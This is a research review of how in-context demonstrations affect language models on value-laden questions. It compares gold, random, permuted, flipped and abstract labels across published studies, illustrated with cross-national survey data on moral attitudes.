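# What in-context demonstrations convey on subjective questions: values or only task format

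## Demonstrations, labels and the ways to test what they convey

In-context learning is the change in a language model's answers that comes from worked examples in its prompt. A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its answers depend on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on the prompt, which is the text a user gives it. As *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) describes, in-context learning only requires the user to place examples before the question, and the weights stay the same.

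Such an example is a demonstration. It has an input, say a film review, and an answer, the label, say "positive". Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the procedure as a formula. With k demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), a new input x and a set C of possible labels, the prediction is

argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x),

which is the label with the highest probability once the examples and the new input are all in the prompt. Without the examples the formula shrinks to P(y | x), and the label that wins is the model's prior answer, the one it would give from training alone.

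A model's answers after demonstrations often depend mostly on what it had learned before seeing them. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to judge sentences from film reviews, first with only an instruction and then with eight correctly labelled demonstrations. Accuracy with the demonstrations was 92.5%, and 89.8% of the answers were the same as before. A high score after demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from them.

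A model's priors also depend on its stage of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then post-train it on sample responses, comparisons between responses and reward signals, until it follows instructions and gives responses that raters like. The post-training material can also contain opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started the main experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* from base models so that earlier instruction training would not affect the results.

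Min and colleagues found that randomly labeling the demonstrations barely lowered accuracy, which suggested that demonstrations convey little beyond the form of a task. But most of their tasks had answers a model could already work out from its training. A question of opinion, morality or taste has no such answer until someone specifies whose view to report.

### What "correct" means when people disagree

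A question is value-laden when informed people can reasonably differ on it because their values, tastes or readings differ. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) separates such questions from ones that are merely unclear. Better instructions would help when people disagree because the instructions were vague, but if people understand the question perfectly and still disagree, there is no single true label to find. The boundary is not sharp. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged either whether outfits had certain features or whether the same outfits broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to find a violation than to find the features. The paper also points to disagreement in tasks that look purely factual, such as deciding whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

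Accuracy on a value-laden question has to mean agreement with somebody's recorded answer, called the gold label. Researchers choose this label in different ways. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which one task was to predict a particular annotator's label and another was to predict the distribution of all the annotators' labels. Work on groups mostly uses the most common answer, as Liu and colleagues do, and as Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) do in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a majority answer hides differences within a group, but defend it as a reproducible yardstick.

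Gold labels based on majority answers leave out disagreement within a country. In *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, a report for the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) give the share of adults in each country who consider various behaviours morally unacceptable. In Brazil the figures were 61% for gambling, 63% for using marijuana, 73% for having an abortion and 21% for getting a divorce. The majority labels are therefore "wrong", "wrong", "wrong" and "not wrong", which omit the 39% who did not condemn gambling. Suppose an experimenter puts these four questions and labels in a prompt and then asks about drinking alcohol. The gold answer is "not wrong", because 32% of Brazilians condemned drinking.

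### Four things an example can carry

The four Brazilian demonstrations could move a model's answer about alcohol in several ways, and only some of them have to do with values.

Demonstrations convey a format and a set of allowed answers. The model can learn from them that a short question is followed by a short verdict, either "wrong" or "not wrong". Pew's respondents could also choose "not a moral issue", but these demonstrations leave that option out. The labels can limit a model's answers very strongly. In *In-Context Fixation*, Ming Liu (2026) gave models eight descriptions of animals labelled with five nonsense words and then described a dog. The models gave between 42% and 67% of the probability to the nonsense words and less than 0.2% to "dog".

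The demonstrations convey a general answering tendency. Three of the four labels are "wrong", so a model could lean towards "wrong" whatever the next question is about. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. When all eight of Ming Liu's demonstrations had the same label, six models got at most 12% of the items from the other class right. In rating tasks, the tendency is a person's habit of scoring high or low, which is information about the person but doesn't show which things they like.

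Demonstrations can identify a viewpoint the model already learned in training, which is the opinion version of task recognition. If the model has learned about Brazilian public opinion, or about some broader outlook that fits the four answers, the demonstrations may lead it to use that knowledge to answer the question about alcohol. But four answers do not identify a viewpoint very precisely. Majorities in Indonesia gave the same four verdicts as majorities in Brazil, and 83% of Indonesians condemned drinking alcohol. A model could therefore reasonably infer Indonesian opinion from the demonstrations and get the Brazilian question wrong.

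Demonstrations can also convey a pattern of judgement that is new to the model. For example, a person might condemn divorce but nothing else they are asked about, for reasons no familiar group shares. The model would not have learned this pattern in training, so it would have to learn how the questions relate to the verdicts from the question-answer pairs in the prompt. Researchers call this task learning.

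"Demonstrations convey values" could mean that they select a viewpoint the model already learned in training, or that they teach it a new one. Selection offers little to a small community that hardly appears in the training text. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between using examples to draw out an existing capability and using them to override a prior, which it calls in-context steerability. Its example of steerability is predicting a particular user's preferences. A model might do that by recognising a familiar type of user or by learning an unfamiliar one, and a good score would not show which it had done.

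### One survey, five sets of labels

Experimenters try to distinguish these possibilities by keeping the questions fixed and changing the labels. Here are Brazil's four questions under the usual treatments.

| Labels | Gambling | Marijuana | Abortion | Divorce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Random | not wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Permuted | wrong | not wrong | wrong | wrong |
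| Flipped | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | wrong |
| Abstract | K | K | K | M |

Demonstrations with gold labels together provide the task format, Brazil's tendency to condemn, a clue to a viewpoint the model already knows, and examples from which it could learn a new one. A good score on alcohol therefore cannot show which of these produced it.

Random labels are chosen by a coin toss for each question, which preserves the format and the allowed answers. Over many tosses the two verdicts come out equally often, so Brazil's tendency disappears, along with any systematic trace of its viewpoint or of a new pattern. A single set of random labels can still match a real viewpoint by chance. The random row in the table matches the majority answers in Hungary, where 60% condemned marijuana and far fewer condemned the other three. A random label is often false on a factual task, but on a survey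 it may be someone else's sincere opinion, so a test needs many draws.

Studies also choose "random" labels differently. Min and colleagues mainly drew every label with equal probability. Kossen and colleagues drew from the labels in the task's training set, which roughly preserves how common each answer is. When Min and colleagues sampled labels in a similar way, the performance gap between gold and random labels shrank further, which suggests that part of the original gap came from answer frequencies.

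Permuting the labels controls exactly for answer frequency. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, shuffles each person's ratings among the same items, so the items, the number of examples and the count of each rating stay the same. The examples still convey the format and the person's answering tendency, but they no longer show which rating the person gave to which item. This removes most of the evidence of the person's viewpoint, along with any new pattern linking items to ratings. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), the smallest model, with 0.13 billion parameters, performed well with permuted labels. The paper's explanation is that this model used only format, topic and answer frequency. The models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters did worse once the labels were permuted.

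Permuting the labels can understate how much viewpoint the gold labels conveyed, especially when there are few examples. Three of Brazil's four labels are the same, so any shuffle that changes them still leaves two correct. Germany's majorities called none of the four behaviours wrong, so its labels are identical and shuffling them changes nothing. Shuffling also preserves the proportion of condemnations, which may itself be a clue, since three out of four suggest a fairly strict public even when they are attached to the wrong questions.

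Flipped labels keep the format and a consistent relation between question and verdict, but that relation is the opposite of Brazil's. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses flipping to set a model's prior against the demonstrations. If the model calls good reviews "negative" after seeing flipped examples, the examples have overridden its prior. This reasoning is less reliable for opinions. Flipping Germany's four answers gives India's, where majorities condemned all four behaviours, so a model that followed those labels might just have moved from one familiar viewpoint to another. Flipping Brazil's answers is a better test of whether a model can follow a new pattern, because the result matches none of the 25 countries. India and Nigeria were the only countries where majorities condemned divorce, and in both at least half condemned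 abortion too.

Studies that flip the demonstration labels score the results differently, so their numbers need careful reading. Wei and colleagues leave the test answers unflipped, so on a two-way task, accuracy well below 50% means that the model followed the demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flips the test answers too, so high accuracy means that the model followed them. Krishna Kumar reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that measure counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label. On a two-way task those labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model.

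Abstract labels replace verdicts such as "wrong" with symbols such as K. Each question is still paired with a consistent label, but the symbols have no meaning of their own, so three Ks out of four do not in themselves show a tendency to condemn. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, use abstract labels to isolate task learning. They remove the task description from the prompt and reassign the symbols at random each time, because they found that even "0" was associated with "negative". A model that knows how opinion varies around the world might still infer that K means "wrong", since the other reading fits no surveyed country, and then answer from that knowledge. Pan and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a model may map patterns in abstract labels back to concepts from training, which would be an advanced form of task recognition.

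### Label sensitivity and its confounds

The simplest summary of these experiments is label sensitivity:

label sensitivity = accuracy with gold labels − accuracy with random labels.

If a model scores 70% with gold labels and 68% with random ones, its label sensitivity is 2 points, and nearly all of its performance came from something other than correct labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) instead defines "sensitivity" as the slope of a line fitted to accuracy as the share of correct labels rises. On a two-answer task, random labels are right about half the time, so if the line fits well, label sensitivity as defined here is about half that slope.

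A model can show positive label sensitivity without having picked up values. Suppose a group answers "wrong" to 75% of all questions, and a model only repeats whichever label is more common in its prompt. With gold labels, the model always answers "wrong" and scores 75%. With random labels, it answers "wrong" half the time and "not wrong" the other half, and averages 50%. Its label sensitivity is 25 points, although it has learned nothing about any particular question. With permuted labels, it would still score 75%. The gap between gold and permuted labels is therefore better evidence on opinion tasks, and the gap between gold and random labels is hard to interpret without it.

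Comparing gold demonstrations with no demonstrations is worse still, because all four things appear together. Asked about alcohol with no examples, a model might answer "not a moral issue" and be marked wrong. Showing it the allowed answers can raise its accuracy without changing its picture of Brazil. Gupta works through an equivalent example for tendencies, in which each person's ratings on a five-point scale centre on either 2 or 4 and move half a point up or down depending on one feature of the item. Without any history, the best guess is 3 and the average error is one point. A model that learns only the person's average halves the error, but it gives every item the same score and does no better than chance at telling which items the person prefers. The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. GPT-3's accuracy often dropped when it went from no examples to one, which *Calibrate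 Before Use* traced to the model repeating that example's label.

Naming the group in the prompt creates a different problem. If the prompt mentions Brazil, the model can adopt a Brazilian viewpoint from the name alone, and scrambling the labels won't change that. Label sensitivity will then look small even if the same labels would have been informative without the name. Mahbub and colleagues name the target group in every condition, including the one without examples. Their comparisons can therefore show whether one set of labels adds more to the name than another, but not whether a model could identify the group from labels alone.

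A prompt in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (2025) avoids this. It lists survey questions with the answers that real respondents gave, tells the model to "act as the human who has given the answers above", and then asks a new question. The researchers had the respondents' party, ideology and region, but used them only for analysis. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a competition entry in which demographic details could be added to a rater's own examples. That suggests a fuller design that compares gold and permuted labels, each with and without the name. If the gap between gold and permuted labels is wide without the name but disappears when the name is included, the labels mostly served the same purpose as the name, which was to point to a viewpoint that the model already had.

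## What survives when the labels are random

In ordinary machine learning, a program trained on randomly labelled film reviews learns nothing useful about them. Min and colleagues tested whether a language model depends on the labels in its prompt in the same way, and found in 2022 that it mostly does not.

### The 2022 experiment

The paper's 12 models are six language models, each used with two methods. The "direct" method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the "channel" method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The six models range in size from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. One of them, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large with extra training on tasks laid out as demonstrations.

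The models answered questions from 26 datasets. Sixteen were classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other ten were multiple-choice tasks, such as school science questions. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, and the researchers repeated each test with five different draws of examples. Because of limited resources, they used only six datasets and three draws for GPT-3 and the second-largest model.

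"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" compared prompts with no demonstrations, with gold labels and with random labels. Gold demonstrations usually beat no demonstrations by a wide margin. Replacing the gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The drop for MetaICL, one of the models tested, was less than a point.

Making every label wrong also did little harm in most cases. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple choice. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J kept 97% of its gain on multiple choice, but it lost nearly 10 points on classification, where it still did better than with no demonstrations.

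Some of these drops are small because the models were close to guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Min and colleagues note that three of the models, used directly, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

### Taking the demonstrations apart

If correct labels contribute so little, something else in the demonstrations must produce the gain. To find it, Min and colleagues removed one feature at a time, using MetaICL and GPT-J on nine datasets. One example in the paper is a task about the sentiment of financial news.

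| Demonstrations | Input | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | News that a company's revenue rose | positive |
| Random labels | The same news | neutral |
| Random words as labels | The same news | unanimity |
| Unrelated text | A description of a colour lithograph | neutral |
| Inputs only | The same news | (none) |
| Labels only | (none) | positive |

With the direct method, replacing random labels from the label set, such as "neutral", with random English words, such as "unanimity", lowered performance by another 5 to 16 points. The channel method lost at most 2 points. The paper's explanation is that this method takes labels as input and never has to produce them.

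The kind of input text also mattered. When sentences from an unrelated news collection replaced the inputs, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method, the exception being direct MetaICL.

The benefit of demonstrations depended on pairing inputs with labels. Prompts with only inputs or only labels did about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. Direct MetaICL kept 95% of its classification gain even when the demonstrations paired random sentences with random labels.

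Min and colleagues concluded that a model takes the relation between inputs and labels mostly from its training data, where good reviews often appear near the word "positive". The demonstrations help it identify the task, which is called task recognition. If learning means picking up the relation shown in the prompt, then on their account the models did not learn new tasks.

### Averages that hide large effects

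*Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a reply from the same year, argues that the result depends on averaging over very different tasks. It fits its sensitivity line to results with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% correct labels:

y = β₀ + β₁s,

where y is accuracy, s is the share of correct labels and the slope β₁ is the sensitivity. Over 17 classification datasets, the slope reached 0.309. Accuracy therefore fell by about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On a two-answer task, random labels would cost about 15 points, far more than 2.6.

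A second measure compares the effect of correct labels with the whole benefit of demonstrations:

(gold − random) / (gold − no demonstrations).

A value near 1 means nearly all the benefit depended on correct labels, and a value near 0 means random labels would have worked about as well.

The slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, so the average describes few of them. On nearly all the datasets with slopes under 0.1, the models could hardly do the task. For example, when GPT-J had to say whether two medical questions meant the same thing, it scored 51% with gold labels and 50% with random ones. Such datasets pull the average drop towards zero, but they show only that the model failed at the task.

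The two papers also disagree about the number of examples. Min and colleagues found that the gap between gold and random labels stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points as they varied the number, apart from 4.4 points on classification with four examples. Their classification test used MetaICL, though, which was the model least affected by labels in the first place. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* used GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on eight datasets that they could do reasonably well, and found that sensitivity rose steadily from one example to 16. (It also varied with model size.)

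More detailed prompts, by contrast, lowered sensitivity to the labels without lowering accuracy. The shortest prompts in the reply gave a tweet and then a label, while the longest asked whether the tweet conveyed its author's hatred of something or someone and offered "True" and "False" as answers. An instruction and correct labels can evidently convey some of the same information, so a small label effect under a detailed prompt doesn't mean that the labels were uninformative.

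### Hate speech and stance

Seven of the original 26 datasets require judgements on which reasonable people often differ. Five of them are about hate speech. In two of these, the task is to decide whether a text is hateful. One uses tweets and the other uses posts from a white supremacist forum. In the other three, all the comments are hateful, and the task is to decide whether the hatred concerns race, religion or national origin. The last two of the seven are about whether a tweet is for or against atheism or feminism, which depends partly on reading the tweet carefully. A dataset on the sentiment of lines of poetry is a borderline case. None of the datasets covers offensiveness separately from hate or what a particular group thinks.

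Min and colleagues name "a few hate speech detection datasets" among the exceptions where random labels noticeably hurt performance. The largest slope in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, 0.815, is also for the posts from the forum. The reply also tested permuted labels, which keep the number of each answer the same, and those results cast doubt on the conclusion that labels matter more on subjective tasks. The figures below are GPT-J's accuracy in per cent.

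| Task | No demonstrations | Gold | Random | Permuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of financial news | 30 | 71 | 20 | 45 |
| Type of question | 22 | 49 | 28 | 30 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 75 | 90 | 54 | 64 |
| Hate: forum posts | 89 | 80 | 64 | 88 |
| Hate: race | 32 | 78 | 55 | 78 |
| Hate: religion | 30 | 80 | 51 | 77 |
| Hate: national origin | 25 | 69 | 54 | 70 |
| Hate: tweets | 43 | 60 | 55 | 54 |
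| Stance on atheism | 25 | 45 | 20 | 44 |

Across the six hate and stance datasets in the table, random labels lowered GPT-J's scores by an average of 19 points, while permuted labels lowered them by 0.3. (This comparison excludes stance on feminism because its published GPT-J figures duplicate those of another dataset.) On the ten remaining datasets, random labels also lowered scores by 19 points, but permuted labels lowered them by 9. GPT-NeoX showed the same contrast, with permuted labels lowering its scores by 3 points on the hate and stance datasets and 10 on the others.

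So most of the apparent label effect on hate speech comes from answer frequency. On the task about race, GPT-J with gold labels scored exactly 78.16% in all five runs, which is what it would score by giving the more common answer to every comment. The paper's second score, macro-F1, weights each possible answer equally, regardless of how rare it is. A model that always gives the more common answer would get 87.7 for that answer and 0 for the other, which averages to 43.9, the published figure. GPT-J had picked up from the demonstrations that most of the hateful comments were not about race, but it did not distinguish between the comments.

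This also explains part of the disagreement between the two papers. Min and colleagues scored classification by macro-F1, while the reply mainly used accuracy. On the task about race, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 23 points and its macro-F1 by 0.3. On financial news they lowered macro-F1 by 36 points, so the effect there does not depend on the choice of score.

However, shuffling labels is a weak test when one answer dominates. About nine in ten of the forum posts are not hateful, so shuffling leaves roughly four in five labels unchanged. A better check in the reply uses equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations for the lopsided hate datasets. Scores then fell by about 19 points for GPT-NeoX (slope 0.189) and 31 for GPT-J (slope 0.308) between all-correct and all-wrong labels. With ordinary demonstrations, the falls on these datasets had averaged 59 and 56 points. Some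 of the effect therefore came from which label was paired with which post.

The tweets have the most even split between labels of the hate datasets, and permuting their labels lowered both models' scores by about 5 points. But even with gold labels the models scored only 58% and 60%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 57%. These results are too weak to show that a handful of examples can teach a model what a particular person considers hate speech.

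### Valid answers and better answers

Demonstrations can raise accuracy by improving a model's judgment or by getting it to give answers that the scoring program accepts. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, separated these two effects on nine classification datasets. They gave five demonstrations to each of four models trained to follow instructions, including ChatGPT.

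They sorted every response into one of three classes. An answer could lie outside the label set, like "neutral" when the choices are "positive" and "negative". It could mean an allowed label but use wording that the program did not recognise, like "none-entailment" for "non-entailment". Or it could be valid. They then followed each question from the prompt without demonstrations to the prompt with them. Correct answers gained when a response moved into the label set count towards "label space", and those gained when the wording became recognisable count towards "format", in each case minus any losses in the other direction. What remains is "discrimination":

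(valid answers that went from wrong to right − valid answers that went from right to wrong) / all questions.

Here are the average contributions in percentage points.

| Model | Label space | Format | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Incorrect labels hardly changed the share of responses that became valid, which fits the small drops reported in 2022. ChatGPT's total gain from demonstrations was 19 points with correct labels and 18 with incorrect ones. Mistral's gain fell from 9 points to 4, so the labels did matter for that model.

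On hate speech, demonstrations often made judgement worse. Discrimination on the forum posts was −16.6 points for ChatGPT, −8.6 for GPT-3.5 Instruct and −6.8 for Mistral. On tweets it was slightly negative for ChatGPT and Mistral and 3.1 points for GPT-3.5 Instruct. Llama 2 has no hate-speech results because its safety training kept it from giving usable answers.

Many answers can change even when the net effect is near zero. Among ChatGPT's valid answers, 13% went from wrong to right and 10% went from right to wrong. Some of these changes must be noise, since the models sampled their words with some randomness and might have given different answers on a second run anyway. Still, the demonstrations may have influenced many answers without moving them reliably towards the gold label.

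The split also depends on how vague the first prompt was. When Long and colleagues listed the allowed labels in the instruction, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 54% to 74%, about the same as with demonstrations, and using both gave no further gain. Llama 2's accuracy, however, rose from 57% to only 63% with the list, compared with 74% with demonstrations.

Examples that resembled the new question helped more. When Long and colleagues selected examples with a program that finds texts with similar meanings, discrimination rose to about 4 points for ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Instruct and 2 for Mistral. The models tended to repeat the labels of the similar examples. When the researchers deliberately retrieved similar examples with the wrong answer, Mistral's discrimination fell to −9.8. Labels can therefore matter a great deal when the model follows examples that closely resemble the question.

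### Inferring an answer and then naming it

In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) propose that a model can do well with label words unrelated to the task because it works in two steps. An inference step produces an internal representation of the answer, and a verbalization step turns that representation into one of the words shown in the prompt. If "cat" replaces "true" and "dog" replaces "false", only the second step has to change.

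The researchers tested this inside four base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Suppose one prompt uses "true" and "false" as labels, and the model is about to answer "true". Another uses "cat" and "dog" with a different test question, and the model is about to answer "dog". They copied the numbers at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second and let the model finish.

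There are three likely outcomes. If the model still outputs "dog", the copied numbers did not yet contain a usable answer. If it outputs "true", they already contained the word. If it outputs "cat", they contained the first prompt's answer in a form that could still be expressed with the second prompt's labels. In Gemma-7B, the output mostly remained "dog" when copying at layers 1 to 17. At layers 18 to 20 it became "cat" at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings, and at later layers "true" gradually replaced "cat". The other models showed a similar sequence, as did tests on film reviews and, less clearly, on news topics.

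One objection is that the copied numbers might represent only the question, which the model then solves again in the later layers. To test this, Tao and colleagues had the first prompt demonstrate a different task, such as telling government documents from fiction, while the second still demonstrated the original task. The answer to the different task carried over in most settings, but less consistently, and they treat this as weaker evidence.

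Renaming the labels barely lowered the largest model's score. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.6% with the labels "true" and "false" and 94.9% with "cat" and "dog". Gemma-7B's score fell from 88.9% to 70.2%.

Tao and colleagues renamed the labels consistently rather than randomising them, so their experiment explains the 2022 result only indirectly. When labels such as "positive" and "negative" are assigned at random, the model can still draw on its training in the inference step and use the words' ordinary meanings to choose between them. If "cat" and "dog" were assigned at random, nothing in the prompt would show which word stood for which answer. The researchers also say they do not know what the model computes during the inference step, and they tested no questions of opinion.

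On an opinion question, the inference step has to produce somebody's opinion. If a model has already learned what Brazilians think about alcohol and identifies the question as being about Brazil, it needs the demonstrations only for the wording of the answer. If either condition fails, it may give another population's opinion in the right format.

### When the model does not know the answer

Min and colleagues told reviewers that their findings should hold only when the model has already learned some relation between inputs and labels in training. They thought random labels "highly unlikely to work" where such training data is sparse, and suggested that practitioners might then do better to collect labelled data and train the model on it.

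If a model's accuracy stays the same when random labels replace gold ones, it may already know the answers or be unable to learn them from the examples. For example, three models might answer two-way questions about the majority views of a small town, where each answer is correct half the time. The first already knows the town's views and scores 85% with either gold or random labels. The second knows nothing about the town and can't learn from examples, so it scores 50% both times. The third also knows nothing about the town but learns from the examples, and it scores 75% with gold labels and 50% with random ones.

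The first two models both have a label sensitivity of zero, but for opposite reasons. The first model's score does not show that it ignores labels, because its answers were already good and correct labels had little to add. This is probably also the reason for a zero on film reviews, where accuracy is high without any demonstrations. A small town's opinions, however, may hardly appear in the training text, in which case a zero more probably means that the examples failed to convey them.

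## Learning labels that contradict the model's expectations, from a few examples to thousands

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from labels, because its accuracy can stay the same whether or not it can. Flipped labels are a better test because the model's prior and the demonstrations then point to opposite answers on a new question, so the model's answer shows which it followed.

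Suppose a model scores 80% on a two-way task with gold labels. If it ignores flipped labels, it will still score 80%. If it follows them perfectly, it will reverse every answer, including the ones it used to get wrong, and score 20%. A simple ratio puts the scores in between on one scale:

(g − f) / (2g − 100),

where g is the percentage correct with gold labels and f is the percentage correct with flipped ones, both marked against the ordinary answers. The ratio is 0 for a model that ignores the flipped labels and 1 for a model that follows them perfectly. A ratio of one half is hard to interpret, because it could come from a model that reverses half its answers or from one that is guessing.

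### Model size and the 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, on six two-label classification tasks that included film reviews, financial news and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Following the flipped labels perfectly would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the ratio of the actual drop to the full drop is 0.84. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Smaller models changed much less and often stayed above 50% even when every label was flipped.

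Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a prior as they get larger, but their evidence that size is the cause is mixed. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, never performed clearly worse than random guessing, so they count it among the "small" models. text-davinci-002 was trained differently from GPT-3 and its size was not public, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of size. The PaLM models are better evidence because they were trained on the same data and differed only in size.

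In a second test, the labels were the nonsense words "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On hate speech, two of OpenAI's Codex models did no better than guessing with eight examples per label, while a later one, code-davinci-002, scored over 80%. That model evidently worked out which nonsense word stood for hate speech, but it may have already had the concept and learned only which word to use for it.

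Pan and colleagues tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They define task recognition by an equation:

P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

If a model only recognises tasks, its predictions depend on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt but not on how they are paired, so shuffling the labels would not change its answers. Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition and abstract labels to measure task learning, on 16 datasets covering sentiment, toxicity, stance, topics and the relations between sentences.

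With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size or the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model needed only 16 to match their accuracy with gold labels. Accuracy improved faster on sentiment than on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

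So the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could learn new labels for the answers in one study but could not reverse the original labels in the other. The datasets differed, but most likely the model could use the pairing of inputs and labels, and the labels' ordinary meanings interfered. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

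### Where flipped labels level off

Kossen and colleagues tested every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt, using Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the labels, because a model's top answer can stay the same while the probability of that answer falls sharply.

Random labels almost always worsened performance by this measure when a model could do the task. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average log probability of the right label fell by 0.34 on hate speech, 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues give this as one reason why Min and colleagues, who used 16 demonstrations, found only a small effect.

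With flipped labels, the larger models learned to give the reversed answers much more often than chance. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. The arbitrary labels "A" and "B" were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than ordinary ones, and it made little difference which letter stood for which answer. An instruction explaining that the labels were reversed helped when there were few demonstrations, but eventually brought no further improvement. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations cannot remove the effect of preferences from training.

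That conclusion fits the curves, but the models are old and their prompts were short. Llama 2 accepted at most about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a plateau at that length is weak evidence about models that accept hundreds of times as many.

Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Part of the disagreement is over the threshold Wei and colleagues used, which was accuracy below 50%. By that standard, a fall from 90% to 60% would not count as overriding the prior, although many answers would have changed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* later found that models with little more than a billion parameters could learn flipped labels on tasks such as hate-speech detection. Some of these models did not use the transformer, the standard design for language models, but transformers gained the most from additional examples.

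The order of the demonstrations also affected the result. Kossen and colleagues gave models demonstrations with ordinary labels followed by an equal number with flipped labels, or the reverse. The models leaned towards whichever labelling rule came last.

The paper's best evidence of new learning comes from a different task, in which models had to identify who wrote each message in a private exchange between two of its authors. The messages could not have been in the training data, so the models could not already know the two people's writing styles. All the models except one small Falcon model beat chance, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones.

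Identifying the writers is a more demanding test than flipping or renaming labels, because the model has to find the distinction in the examples. A model that reverses "positive" and "negative" still uses a distinction it learned in training and changes only the words for it. Learning an unfamiliar person's tastes would require something similar to identifying writers, although a single verdict on a film contains fewer clues to the reviewer's taste than a message may contain to its author.

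### Eight flipped examples

Krishna Kumar revisited the question in 2025 with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, eight tasks and one to eight demonstrations. The paper reports that no model adopted the reversed meanings. But its "override rate" would be zero for any model, as explained earlier, so its accuracy scores are more informative. The table below gives the percentage correct with eight demonstrations on the film-review dataset SST-2 and a hate-speech dataset, along with the ratio defined above.

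| Model | Films: gold | Films: flipped | Ratio | Hate: gold | Hate: flipped | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 37.4 | 0.65 | 75.2 | 34.6 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5 | 47.4 | 0.53 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 90.7 | 55.8 | 0.43 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8 | 60.9 | 0.37 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 0.48 | 78.1 | 36.4 | 0.74 |
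| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2 | 66.9 | 0.25 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7 | 81.6 | 0.11 | 69.1 | 57.3 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1 | 63.0 | 0.35 | 75.1 | 43.1 | 0.64 |

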